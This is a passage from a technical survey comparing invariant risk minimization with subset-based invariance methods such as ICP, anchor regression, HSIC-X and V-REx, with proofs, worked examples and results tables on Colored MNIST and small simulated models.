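The penalty is zero if scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment. At λ = 0, IRMv1 is ordinary training with equal weight on each environment. Training normally uses small random batches, which give noisy estimates of the derivative. Squaring one of these estimates would inflate the penalty by the estimate's variance, so Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the estimates from two separate batches.

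### Which linear predictors pass

A representation in a neural network usually has hundreds of components, so reducing it to one number may look like a large sacrifice. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that linear predictors lose nothing. Let v be the vector of coefficients, so that the prediction is v·X, and let every R_e be convex and differentiable. Some linear Phi, with one w optimal on top of it in every environment, produces the predictor v if and only if

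v · ∇R_e(v) = 0 for every environment e

To prove one direction, suppose w is optimal on top of a matrix Phi in every environment, and let v = Phiᵀw. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is Phi ∇R_e(v), which is zero because w is optimal. Multiplying by w gives v · ∇R_e(v) = 0. For the other direction, suppose v · ∇R_e(v) = 0 in every environment, and let Phi(X) be the single number v·X. The derivative of R_e(w·v) at w = 1 is v · ∇R_e(v), which is zero. Because R_e is convex, w = 1 is optimal in every environment.

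For squared loss, the condition says that the prediction error Y − v·X times the prediction v·X averages zero in each environment. In the running example, with v = (a1, a2), it becomes

s·(a1² + 2·a1·a2 + 2·a2² − a1 − 2·a2) + a2² = 0

For one value of s, this equation describes an ellipse of infinitely many predictors, including the least-squares fits on X1, on X2 and on both. When the equation must hold for both s = 10 and s = 20, subtracting one version from the other leaves ten times the expression in brackets, so that expression must be zero. Then a2 must also be zero, which leaves a1² = a1. Only v = (0, 0) and v = (1, 0) satisfy both equations, and (1, 0) has the lower training loss. Two environments are therefore enough here to rule out every linear combination that uses X2. The two solutions are separate points, which illustrates why the problem is nonconvex and why the result of training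 can depend on where it starts.

IRMv1 gets close to (1, 0) but does not reach it. If a1 adjusts along with a2, the penalty near this point grows with the fourth power of a2, while the training loss falls in proportion to a2. A small positive weight on X2 therefore always lowers the total. The sample code published with IRM weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the training loss. With that λ and s = 10 and 20, the minimum lies at about a1 = 0.994 and a2 = 0.055. If an intervention sets X2 to 1,000, the weight on X2 adds 55 to every prediction.

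*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) finds that, among other penalties, some remove an unstable feature completely once λ passes a finite threshold, while others only shrink its weight. Another weakness of IRMv1 is that it can give zero penalty to nonlinear predictors that are not invariant.

### The 2019 experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on a larger version of the running example, with ten stable and ten unstable variables and 1,000 samples from three training environments. In some variants a hidden variable affected everything, and in others the method received only mixtures of the variables. IRMv1 recovered the true coefficients more accurately than ordinary training and ICP in every variant, and its errors were mostly orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary training's. ICP rejected most variables, so its errors were small on the unstable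 ones and large on the stable ones. A fairer comparison would have used a subset method that picks the most predictive accepted subset.

Their better-known experiment is Colored MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and the experiment adds a misleading color to each image:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get a preliminary label of 0, and digits 5 to 9 get a 1.
2. The final label is the preliminary label, flipped with probability 25%.
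3. The image is red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that the color disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

A rule that uses only the digit can be right 75% of the time in all three environments. A rule that uses only the color is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. Because of the label noise, color is the better predictor during training. The table gives the accuracies, averaged over ten runs for the trained networks.

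| Predictor | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that uses only the digit | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training produced a network that relied mainly on color. Its training accuracy of 87.4% is slightly above the 85% that the best possible rule would average on new images from the training environments, so the network probably memorized some of the noisy labels too. IRMv1's training accuracy was about 17 points lower, but its test accuracy was about 50 points higher. Its test accuracy was still 6 points below that of the network that never saw color, so it had not discarded color completely.

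Here the penalty depends on how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy in each environment. A network that uses only color and assigns 85% probability to the label associated with that color is overconfident in the environment where color is right 80% of the time and underconfident where it is right 90% of the time. Scaling its outputs down would reduce the loss in the first environment and scaling them up would reduce it in the second, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the scale is nonzero in both. A network that uses only the digit and assigns 75% is calibrated in both environments and has zero penalty. But the color rule's penalty is only about 0.015 summed over the two environments, while its summed cross-entropy is about 0.28 lower than the digit rule's. λ therefore has to exceed roughly 19 for the digit rule to have the lower objective.

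Colored MNIST is a favorable test for IRM because the only thing that changes between environments is the correlation the method should ignore. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a competing technique, which matches the distribution of the representation within each class, could in principle solve Colored MNIST equally well. Later comparisons on real data have been much less favorable to IRM.

The relationship between color and label must also vary across the training environments. If color had disagreed with the label 15% of the time in both, the environments would have been identical, and IRM would have had no basis for dropping color. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns more generally that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM for text classification, therefore uses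 training sets in which the strength of the misleading correlations differs.

Arjovsky and colleagues accept that some problems don't need IRM. If some function predicts perfectly in every environment, ordinary training on enough varied data should approach it. They also expect ordinary training to do well on photographs labeled by people, because the label then depends on the image in nearly the same way everywhere. They see more use for invariance when the label doesn't come from someone looking at the input, such as when the input is an X-ray and the label is the same patient's biopsy result.

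### Anchor regression

Other methods also use all the variables but replace the function criterion with a different condition. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Anchor regression*, replaces the pass-or-fail condition with a dial. It needs an "anchor", a variable from outside the system that shifts it, such as the label of the environment. With environment labels as anchors and all variables centered, it chooses the linear coefficients b that minimize

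(average squared deviation of the errors from their environment's mean) + γ · (average squared environment mean of the errors)

where the errors are Y − b·X. The two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so γ = 1 gives least squares. At γ = 0 the method ignores differences between environment means. As γ grows, it approaches the instrumental-variable estimate, which economists use to estimate causal effects when a hidden variable affects both X and Y.

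Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove in their main theorem that, in a linear model, the objective equals the worst expected squared error over all shifts of limited size in the directions in which the anchors moved the training data. The size limit grows with γ. These shifts can be in Y itself or in hidden variables, and the function criterion covers neither case.

In their example, the anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, H is hidden, X is A + H plus noise, and Y is X + 2H plus noise. H and both noise terms have variance 1. The anchor coefficient is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table shows the expected squared error when A no longer varies and X shifts by a constant.

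| γ | Coefficient on X | Error, no shift | Error, shift of 1.8 | Error, shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Infinite (causal effect) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient does better than the anchor coefficient at γ = 5 only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. In a second example, where the shift affects the hidden variable, the causal coefficient does worse than the other three at every strength of shift. So anchor regression is a good compromise for moderate shifts. But it depends on shifts in the mean. In the running example, every variable has mean zero in both environments, so the γ term is zero and anchor regression gives the pooled least-squares coefficients, 1/16 and 15/16, whatever γ is.

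### Stable residuals

*Exploiting Independent Instruments* (Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the rest of the error distribution as well. Its method, HSIC-X, looks for a function f that makes the error Y − f(X) independent of an outside variable, which can again be the environment. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is zero only if two variables are independent. Several functions may meet this condition, so the variant HSIC-X-pen adds the prediction loss to the objective, with the largest weight at which a statistical test still does not reject independence.

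Saengkyongam and colleagues study a model in which the outside variable affects Y only through the inputs. They prove that if the error of f is independent of the outside variable, the expected loss of f stays the same when that variable's distribution changes, provided the new distribution produces only values that could occur in training. They also prove that, if the possible shifts include one strong enough to remove the hidden confounding of the affected inputs, no function has a lower worst-case loss than the best function whose error is independent of the outside variable. In a simulation where one hidden variable affected both Y and an input that the shifts left alone, HSIC-X-pen used that input and predicted better than the true causal function under small shifts. It was also much more robust than least squares.

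The running example violates this model's assumption because the environments change the noise in Y directly. The error Y − X1 has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The error Y − X2 is the noise in X2 with its sign reversed, and it has variance 1 in both. The predictor f(X) = X2 is the only linear one whose error has the same variance in both environments, so HSIC-X would choose X2, the child of Y, and discard X1, the parent.

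REx, a variant of IRM that *From Approximation to Emergence* describes, has the same problem. It requires similar losses across environments, and the predictor based on X2 has exactly the same loss in each one. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), methods that infer causes from equal losses need the causal predictor to have the same loss in every environment, while methods that compare conditional means do not. This supports the complaint that residual tests reject good predictors when noise levels differ between environments.

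### Invariant subspaces

Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, stay closest to the linear form of IRM. They study a linear relation between X and Y whose coefficients change over time, and they call a coefficient vector b time-invariant if

Cov(Y − b·X, b·X) = 0 at every time

For centered variables and squared loss, this is the condition v · ∇R_e(v) = 0 with time points as environments. The method splits the input space into perpendicular parts that are uncorrelated with each other at all times. These parts need not line up with individual variables. The parts in which the best coefficients stay constant form the invariant subspace, and the rest form the residual subspace.

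The example has two inputs, X1 and X2, whose true coefficients drift steadily from about (3.60, 0.23) to about (1.87, 1.23). Both coefficients change, so a regression on the two inputs is unstable. But the coefficients always equal (1, √3) plus a changing multiple of (√3, −1). The inputs' components along these two directions are always uncorrelated, although their variances change. The predictor X1 + √3·X2 therefore satisfies the condition throughout.

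Lazzaretto and colleagues estimate the invariant part from the whole history, which gives them plenty of data, and use it alone when nothing is known about the present. When some recent observations are available, they fit the changing part to those and add it. Since the changing part has fewer dimensions than the full problem, fitting it takes fewer recent observations. In a simulation with ten inputs, seven invariant dimensions and 6,000 past observations, the invariant part explained less of the variation than least squares did in the training data, but more after the coefficients moved outside their historical range. The method assumes that the split into two subspaces will remain valid, which past data can't confirm.

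## When the two criteria give the same predictor

Selecting some of the variables is a special case of computing a function of all of them. A subset method therefore searches a small part of the space that IRM searches, and the two return the same predictor when the best accepted function lies in that part.

### Every accepted subset is an accepted function

Suppose the conditional mean minimizes the expected loss, as it does for squared loss and log loss. Let S be a subset that passes the subset criterion, and let f_S be the mean of Y given X_S, as before.

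1. Y given X_S has the same distribution in every environment, so it also has the same mean in every environment.
2. Set Phi(X) = X_S. The best predictor on top of Phi is the mean of Y given X_S, and by step 1 this is f_S in every environment.
3. Phi therefore passes the function criterion.
4. IRM minimizes the training loss over everything that passes the function criterion. This includes f_S for each accepted S, so IRM's training loss is never higher than that of the best accepted subset.

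The argument assumes unlimited data and an exact solution of the IRM objective. It uses only the means from step 1, so it also applies to subsets that pass the weaker form of the subset criterion. If Y given X_S has the same full distribution in every environment, the condition on the loss is unnecessary, because the best prediction under any loss depends only on that distribution. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, use this to show that IRM relaxes the requirement that Y be independent of the environment given Phi(X).

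So the two methods can differ only if some accepted function that is not based on an accepted subset has a strictly lower training loss than the best f_S. Otherwise, the best f_S solves the IRM problem, and both methods return it unless there is a tie.

A function that predicts Y better than the stable blanket must use a child of Y that the environments intervene on, or a descendant of such a child, because no function of the remaining variables does better. Kühne and colleagues construct such a function by taking the difference between two disturbed variables. It works only while the environments shift both variables by the same amount, so a lower training loss does not guarantee a lower OOD risk.

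IRMv1 accepts still more predictors. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues prove in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that every predictor that passes the exact function criterion also has zero IRMv1 penalty. If multiplying the predictions by some number c lowered the loss in one environment, then c·w would do better than w on top of Phi there, so w would not be optimal. A predictor with zero penalty can still fail the exact criterion, because a zero penalty only rules out improvements by rescaling.

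### The same relation in linear form

For linear predictors with squared loss, one can compare the two criteria equation by equation. Let b be a vector of coefficients that is zero outside S. In linear form, the subset criterion asks that the prediction error be uncorrelated with each selected variable in each environment:

E_e[X_j (Y − b·X)] = 0 for every j in S and every environment e

*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) calls a set with this property LLS-invariant, for "linear least squares". The paper notes that the property does not guarantee equal conditional means, but that adding hand-picked nonlinear features to the equations brings it closer to doing so.

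Multiply the equation for X_j by its coefficient b_j and add up the results. Since b_j is zero outside S, the sum is

E_e[(b·X)(Y − b·X)] = 0 for every environment e

This is the condition for linear IRM. If every term is zero, the sum is zero, so every predictor that satisfies the subset criterion also satisfies IRM. But the sum can also be zero when positive and negative terms cancel. With k selected variables, the subset criterion imposes k equations per environment and IRM imposes one.

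In the running example, the mean of X1 times the error is s·(1 − a1 − a2), and the mean of X2 times the error is s·(2 − a1 − 2·a2) − a2. Weighting these by a1 and a2 and adding them gives IRM's condition, up to sign. The table shows the two means at s = 10 and the weighted sum at both training values of s.

| Coefficients (a1, a2) | X1 × error, s = 10 | X2 × error, s = 10 | Weighted sum, s = 10 | Weighted sum, s = 20 |
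|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.657) | −1.57 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.43 |
| (1/11, 10/11), least squares at s = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| (1/16, 15/16), pooled least squares | 0 | −0.31 | −0.29 | 0.29 |

The predictor in the second row passes IRM's condition at s = 10 only because its two terms cancel, and they no longer cancel at s = 20. In the first row, the error is correlated with X2, which doesn't matter for either criterion because the coefficient on X2 is zero.

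With both environments, only the predictors (0, 0) and (1, 0) satisfy IRM's condition, as the previous section showed. The subset criterion allows the same two, because the least-squares coefficients for {X2} and for {X1, X2} change with s. Both methods then choose (1, 0), the predictor that uses only X1. Two environments are enough for IRM here because there are only two coefficients. With more variables, one equation per environment generally leaves more ways for terms to cancel.

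*Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogenous Environments* (2021) presents CoCo, a method that keeps the separate equations without listing subsets. It multiplies each coefficient by the corresponding component of the gradient and drives every product to zero in every environment. A product is zero only if the variable has no weight or the error is uncorrelated with it, which is the subset criterion in linear form. The method searches over coefficients continuously, as IRM does. The paper finds that CoCo needs fewer environments than IRM to identify the causal coefficients and trains more stably.

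Both linear forms can also miss the same relation. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example Y = X², where X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that differs between environments. The mean of XY is zero, so the only linear predictor that satisfies either condition is zero, even though X determines Y exactly. Adding X² as a second column would let both methods find the relation.

### Colored MNIST with two bits

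Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to a problem small enough that one can check every possible function. The outcome Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two inputs give the digit's class and its color, and each differs from Y as often as in the original experiment.

There are only four possible inputs, so Phi matters only through which of them it groups together. The four inputs form 15 non-empty groups. The mean of Y within a group stays the same for every error rate of the color in just five of them:

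- all four inputs together
- the two inputs with digit +1
- the two inputs with digit −1
- the two inputs in which digit and color agree
- the two inputs in which they disagree

Phi passes only if every group it forms is on this list. It can put all inputs together, divide them by digit, or divide them by whether digit and color agree. The last division passes but doesn't help predict Y, because Y averages zero in both groups. That leaves two different predictors, the constant 0 and the one that predicts 0.5 or −0.5 depending on the digit.

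The subset criterion accepts only two of the four subsets, the empty set and the digit alone. The function criterion accepts one additional function, the comparison of digit and color, but that function predicts no better than the constant. Both methods therefore choose the digit.

The table gives the expected loss, which here is half the squared error. The training column averages the two training environments.

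| Predictor | Training loss | Loss when the color is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.218 | 0.985 |
| Digit only (IRM and best accepted subset) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Constant 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When digit and color conflict, the predictor from ordinary training follows the color. Its sign is wrong 90% of the time in the reversed environment, and its loss there is almost twice that of always predicting 0.

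Any two environments with different color error rates give this list of accepted predictors, because any group mean of Y that depends on the error rate differs between them. IRMv1 also finds the digit in this case, although it can fail when the digit is a more reliable signal.

This agreement depends on someone having already extracted the digit and the color from the image.

### When every variable except Y can change

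In the two-bit model, the digit is a child of Y, and it passes because no environment changes the way Y produces it. Arjovsky and colleagues allow much more varied environments, including every intervention on the inputs that keeps the graph free of loops. Wang and Veitch observe that a larger class of environments leaves fewer invariant predictors, because each predictor must work in all of them.

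Arjovsky and colleagues state that, for this class, a predictor is invariant across all environments if and only if it has the lowest possible OOD risk, and if and only if it is the mean of Y given the direct causes of Y. They do not prove this, but for squared loss the main part has a short proof.

Let m(x) be the mean of Y when its parents have the values they take in x. Consider an environment in which interventions set every input to a constant, so that X = x with certainty. Nothing has changed the mean of Y given its parents, so Y has mean m(x) there. Phi(X) always equals Phi(x) in this environment, and the best prediction on top of it is therefore m(x). An accepted Phi has one w that is optimal everywhere, so

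w(Phi(x)) = m(x)

The same argument applies to every x, because there is an environment for each one. Every accepted function Phi therefore gives the predictor m. An accepted subset S is the special case Phi(X) = X_S, so it also gives m. The two criteria therefore agree, and the rule for choosing among accepted candidates does not affect the predictor.

The claim about OOD risk follows from the same environments. When X = x, the expected squared error of a predictor f is the variance of Y plus (f(x) − m(x))². In the running example, the noise variance can reach its cap in any environment. If f differs from m at a single x, its OOD risk is therefore above the cap, while the OOD risk of m equals the cap, so m is the only optimal predictor. If the noise variance were instead fixed, and small for some values of the parents, f could differ slightly from m at those values without raising its worst-case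 error. In that case m would still be optimal, but other predictors could tie with it.

The linear version accepts one additional predictor, the zero predictor. With X fixed at x, linear IRM requires (v·x)(v·x − m(x)) = 0. If m(x) = b·x, the only vectors v that meet this condition for every x are 0 and b. Linear IRM accepts the zero predictor even in an environment where Y averages 5, because a linear w can only multiply the prediction by a number, and the result is still zero. This is why (0, 0) appears next to (1, 0) in the running example, and only the training loss rules it out.

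Kühne and colleagues show that the stable blanket is optimal in the worst case under a weaker assumption than interventions that fix every input. They assume that every environment e has a counterpart e' in which the variables in the stable blanket have the same distribution as in e, and the children and descendants that the removal step excludes add no information about Y once the remaining variables are known. In e', no function of all the variables can do better than the stable blanket. The stable blanket has the same error in e and e', so every other predictor has a worst-case error at least as high.

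These arguments concern all environments that may occur, not only the training ones, so both methods may still keep a child of Y that no training environment disturbs.

### Agreeing on a constant when a better predictor exists

Kühne and colleagues also give a case in which strong interventions on one input are not enough. Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. X2 is also 0 or 1, and the environment controls how it depends on Y. X1 equals Y when X2 = 0, but when X2 = 1 it differs from Y with a fixed probability p below one half. X1 is like an instrument's reading of Y, and X2 indicates whether the instrument is in a mode where it sometimes errs.

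The stable blanket is empty, because X2 is an intervened child of Y and X1 is downstream of X2. If the environments vary freely in how X2 depends on Y, no function of the inputs gives a better invariant predictor. When X2 = 1, the mean of Y given both inputs depends on how often each value of Y leads to X2 = 1. Grouping input values removes this dependence only if they are all in one group. Both criteria therefore accept only the constant predictor 1/2, whose expected squared error is 1/4.

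Yet a simple rule does better in every environment. It predicts X1 when X2 = 0. When X2 = 1, it predicts 1 − p if X1 = 1 and p if X1 = 0. Its expected squared error is at most p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for p = 0.1. The rule fails both criteria because in most environments some other predictor is better. Both criteria require a predictor to be optimal given its inputs in every environment, but here a user would prefer one that does well in all of them without being optimal.

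### Two stable variables and the wrong choice

The next failure comes from the choice among accepted candidates. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two inputs, X1 and X2, that take the values −1, 0 and 1, and an outcome Y that is −1 or 1. X1 takes each value with probability 1/3 in every environment. X2 is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, and −1 and 1 with probability 1/3 − θ each, where θ varies across environments between −1/6 and 1/3.

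In every environment, the mean of Y is 0.3·X1 given X1 alone and 0.3·X2 given X2 alone, so each variable is stable by itself. The mean given both changes with θ, so the pair is not stable. Kamath and colleagues checked all 511 non-empty groups of the nine possible inputs by computer and found that, for almost every choice of two or more training environments, IRM accepts only predictors that use at most one of the two variables. IRM therefore has the same useful candidates as a subset method.

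The expected losses, again half the squared error, are

- 0.47 for the predictor 0.3·X1
- 0.47 + 0.09·θ for the predictor 0.3·X2

X2 helps prediction only when it isn't 0, so its predictor improves as θ falls. If θ is negative in all the training environments, X2 has a lower training loss than X1, so IRM and the rule that takes the most predictive accepted subset both choose X2. At θ = −0.1, for example, X2's loss is 0.461 and X1's is 0.47. But as θ approaches 1/3, X2 is almost always 0 and its loss approaches 0.5, no better than always predicting 0, while X1's loss stays at 0.47.

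More data would not correct this choice. The training environments already identify the stable predictors correctly, but the methods go wrong by ranking them by training loss. Averaging the two stable predictors, as stabilized regression might do when their training losses are close, gives a loss of 0.455 + 0.0675·θ. At θ = −0.1 this is lower than the loss of either predictor alone, and its worst case is about 0.478. ICP would avoid X2, but only by returning the empty set, since {X1} and {X2} have no variable in common.

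If the user knew how far θ could rise, ranking the candidates by worst-case loss would select X1. Kamath and colleagues point out that one could also require the joint distribution of Y and Phi(X) to stay the same, which rules out X2. They consider this too strict in general, because it excludes every predictor whenever the overall distribution of Y changes.

### When Y causes the inputs and its base rate shifts

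A change in how common each outcome is can also make the subset and function criteria fail. Wang and Veitch discuss a system used in 11 clinics in Thailand to screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The disease, the lighting and the state of the camera all affect the photograph. Suppose damaged blood vessels look the same in every clinic, but the disease is more common in some. The same visible damage then implies different probabilities of disease in different clinics, so no function of the photograph has a stable relation to the diagnosis.

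Wang and Veitch test this in the two-bit problem. Y is the cause of both bits, and the digit still disagrees with it 25% of the time, but the share of cases with Y = +1 now differs between four training environments. Bayes' rule gives the probability that Y is +1 when the digit says +1:

| Share with Y = +1 | Color error rate | Probability of Y = +1 given digit +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% |
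| 30% | 15% | 56% |
| 70% | 5% | 88% |
| 90% | 20% | 96% |

The digit, the color, and the pair of bits all fail both criteria. The empty set fails too, because the mean of Y differs between environments. None of the four gives a stable mean of Y, so neither method can select any of them.

With a subset method, the user at least learns that no subset passed. IRMv1 returns a predictor anyway, because it treats the constraint as a penalty. The predictor Wang and Veitch obtained with IRMv1 still relies on the color and predicts +1 only when the digit and color bits are both +1. In a test environment where the outcomes are balanced and the color disagrees with the outcome 90% of the time, it is right in 42.5% of cases, while predicting from the digit alone would be right in 75%.

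The remedy is to reweight the examples so that every environment has the same share of each outcome. After reweighting, the probability of Y = +1 given digit +1 is 75% in every environment, and the digit satisfies both criteria. Wang and Veitch found that IRMv1 with this reweighting relies almost entirely on the digit and reaches the best possible test accuracy of 75%.

But reweighting is harmful when causation runs the other way. In a second experiment, the digit causes Y, and the base rate of Y differs because the environments have different shares of each digit class. The digit is then a stable predictor without reweighting, and plain IRMv1 finds it. After reweighting, the probability of Y = +1 given digit +1 is about 88% in one environment and 56% in another, and the method learns to predict 0 for every input. According to Wang and Veitch, people who use IRM routinely balance the outcomes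 this way, often without documenting it. Whether to reweight depends on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. In the original two-bit problem, where the outcomes are balanced, the data fit both directions equally well.

A shift in the base rate may raise the loss only slightly. If the distribution of Phi(X) given Y is the same in every environment, moving to a new one only reweights the loss on each outcome by how much more or less common that outcome has become. If the share of Y = +1 goes from 50% to 55%, the expected loss can rise by at most 10%. A user who expects shifts of this size could keep the digit even though it does not exactly satisfy either criterion.

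Reweighting by outcome does not help when an unobserved cause of Y varies between environments. Wang and Veitch's example is predicting whether readers will judge a product review helpful. Upbeat people may be more likely to write cheerful reviews and to call a review helpful, and book buyers may be more or less upbeat than electronics buyers. The same text may then be more likely to be voted helpful for one kind of product than for the other. There may be no predictor that either criterion accepts unless we assume something about how the hidden cause acts, for example that its effect adds to the effect of the text.

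## What has to stay the same: distributions, means, decisions or risks

Critics of each approach have found small examples in which it goes wrong. In the running example, ICP rejects X1, the only reliable input. Kühne and colleagues describe a problem in which IRM accepts an input whose relation to Y reverses after training. Kamath and colleagues describe one in which the IRMv1 form of the constraint leads to a worse predictor than ordinary training. In all three cases, the two sides disagree because they require different things to stay the same across environments, not because one uses subsets and the other functions, and the disagreement goes away once they require the same thing.

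### Four requirements

Let Phi(X) be the information that a predictor uses, which can be a subset X_S or any other function of the inputs. Four requirements are in use:

- **Distribution:** given Phi(X), Y has the same distribution in every environment.
- **Mean:** given Phi(X), Y has the same mean in every environment.
- **Decision:** given Phi(X), the same decision about Y is best in every environment. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the more likely answer.
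- **Scalar:** multiplying all predictions by one number does not lower the loss in any environment.

Whatever meets the distribution requirement also meets the mean requirement. If Y is 0 or 1, the more likely value is 1 exactly when the mean is above 1/2, so equal means lead to equal best decisions. A predictor that equals a stable mean also meets the scalar requirement, as the previous section showed. None of these implications holds in reverse, and neither the decision requirement nor the scalar requirement implies the other.

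In IRM, the loss function determines which requirement applies. Squared loss leads to the mean requirement. Lopez-Paz notes that with cross-entropy and an unrestricted classifier w, IRM requires Y to be independent of the environment given Phi(X), because the best prediction is the full list of class probabilities. The 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes, leads to the decision requirement. Restricting w to a single multiplier leads to the scalar requirement.

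Subset methods also allow a choice of what has to stay the same. Patel compares environments through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values of Y are. A Gaussian kernel compares whole distributions, and a linear kernel compares only means. With a kernel that is always zero, the method accepts every subset.

### The running example under each requirement

The table applies the requirements to the training environments s = 10 and s = 20. For the decision requirement, the task is to guess whether Y is positive. The last row covers equal risk, a separate requirement that the next subsection explains.

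| Requirement | What passes | Choice with the best training score |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | no subset | none |
| Mean | the empty set, {X1} | Y = X1, average error 15 |
| Decision (sign of Y) | the empty set, {X1}, {X2} | the sign of X2, right 93% and 95% of the time |
| Scalar, linear predictors | Y = 0, Y = X1 | Y = X1, average error 15 |
| Equal risk, linear predictors | Y = X2 | Y = X2, error 1 |

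No subset meets the distribution requirement because the variance s of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. No linear combination of the inputs meets it either. The mean of Y given c1·X1 + c2·X2 is stable only if c2 = 0 or c1 = −2·c2. The remaining variance of Y is s in the first case and 2s in the second, so it differs between the environments in both. ICP therefore rejects X1 because it compares distributions, and a function method that compared distributions would reject X1 too.

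The decision requirement errs in the other direction by accepting X2. Given X2, the mean of Y is 0.952·X2 in one environment and 0.976·X2 in the other, so the best guess for the sign of Y is the sign of X2 in both. Guessing from X1 is right only 75% of the time, so a method that looks for the most accurate stable guess selects X2. If a new environment reverses the sign of X2, guessing from X2 is right 5% to 7% of the time at the same noise levels. The pair {X1, X2} fails the requirement, because the best guess is the sign of X1 + s·X2. With X1 = 15 and X2 = −1, the sum is positive at s = 10 and negative at s = 20.

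### Equal risk

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a method called REx that compares losses instead of predictions. Its simpler version, V-REx, minimizes

(sum over e of R_e(f)) + λ · (variance of R_e(f) across the training environments)

Here λ weights a penalty on differences in loss between environments. At λ = 0, this is ordinary training with equal weight on each environment. As λ grows, the predictor is pushed toward the same loss in all of them. On Colored MNIST, this favors the digit over the color, because only predictions from color have an error rate that differs between the training environments.

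Neither IRM's requirement nor REx's implies the other, although *RMBRec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, lists REx among three widely used variants of IRM. In the example with two stable variables in the previous section, the distribution of Y given X2 is the same in every environment, but the loss of the predictor 0.3·X2 changes. In the running example, the loss of the predictor Y = X2 is the same in every environment, but the mean of Y given X2 changes.

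The running example shows what equal risk selects. The error of the predictor a1·X1 + a2·X2 is

(1 − a1 − a2)·X1 + (1 − a2)·(noise in Y) − a2·(noise in X2)

so its expected squared error is

s·[(1 − a1 − a2)² + (1 − a2)²] + a2²

This error is the same at s = 10 and s = 20 only if the bracket is zero, which requires a2 = 1 and a1 = 0. With a large λ, V-REx therefore predicts Y = X2. Ordinary training already comes close, with weights of 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on X2 and errors of 0.92 and 0.96 in the two environments. V-REx moves the remaining 1/16 from X1, the cause of Y, to X2, its effect.

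Requiring equal risk works better when something else varies. The table gives the weights (a1, a2) when only one of the three noise variances differs between environments and the other two are 1.

| What varies | Equal risk, lowest training loss | Most predictive subset with a stable mean |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of X1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Noise in Y | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Noise in X2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

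The two requirements disagree only when the noise in Y varies across environments. Even the best predictor then has a higher loss in the noisier environment, so it fails the equal-risk requirement.

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risk across environments identifies the causal coefficients in a linear model if the environments fix each input at three different values and don't change the equation for Y or its noise. When an environment sets one input to a constant x, the expected squared error of a linear predictor is a quadratic function of x. A quadratic that isn't constant takes any given value at most twice, so if the risk is equal at three values of x, the quadratic must be constant. Only the causal coefficients make it constant for every input.

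Their simulations match the algebra. They reran the linear experiments of Arjovsky and colleagues and measured the squared error of the estimated coefficients. In one variant where the noise in Y varied, the error for the coefficients of the non-causal inputs was about 0.10 for IRM and 19 for REx. In the matching variant where the noise in the non-causal inputs varied, both errors were below 0.01.

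Krueger and colleagues also tried subtracting the variance of Y from each environment's loss before comparing losses, but this did not solve the problem. The running example suggests why. The variance of Y there is 2s, so any predictor that passes the corrected test has an error of 2s + a2² and never does better than always predicting 0.

On the original Colored MNIST test, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy and IRMv1 66.9%. V-REx used settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen for IRMv1 with the help of the test data, so neither number shows how well the methods work when tuned without it. V-REx had a clearer advantage when the mix of digits or colors also differed between the training environments. In a search over 340 random settings for each of three strongly unbalanced variants, IRMv1 never beat chance, while REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials.

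### A best guess that never changes in training

Kühne and colleagues use the 0–1 loss for their example against IRM. The environments are numbered E = 1, 2 and 3 in training and E = 8 in the test:

- X1 is 1 with probability E/10, and otherwise 0.
- Y is 1 with probability 3/4 if X1 = 1, and with probability 1/4 if X1 = 0.
- X2 is a copy of Y that is wrong with probability E/10.

| Environment | Chance of Y = 1 given X2 = 1 | Chance of Y = 1 given X2 = 0 | Accuracy of guessing X2 | Accuracy of guessing X1 |
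|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 1 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 90% | 75% |
| E = 2 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 80% | 75% |
| E = 3 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 70% | 75% |
| E = 8 (test) | 0.32 | 0.88 | 20% | 75% |

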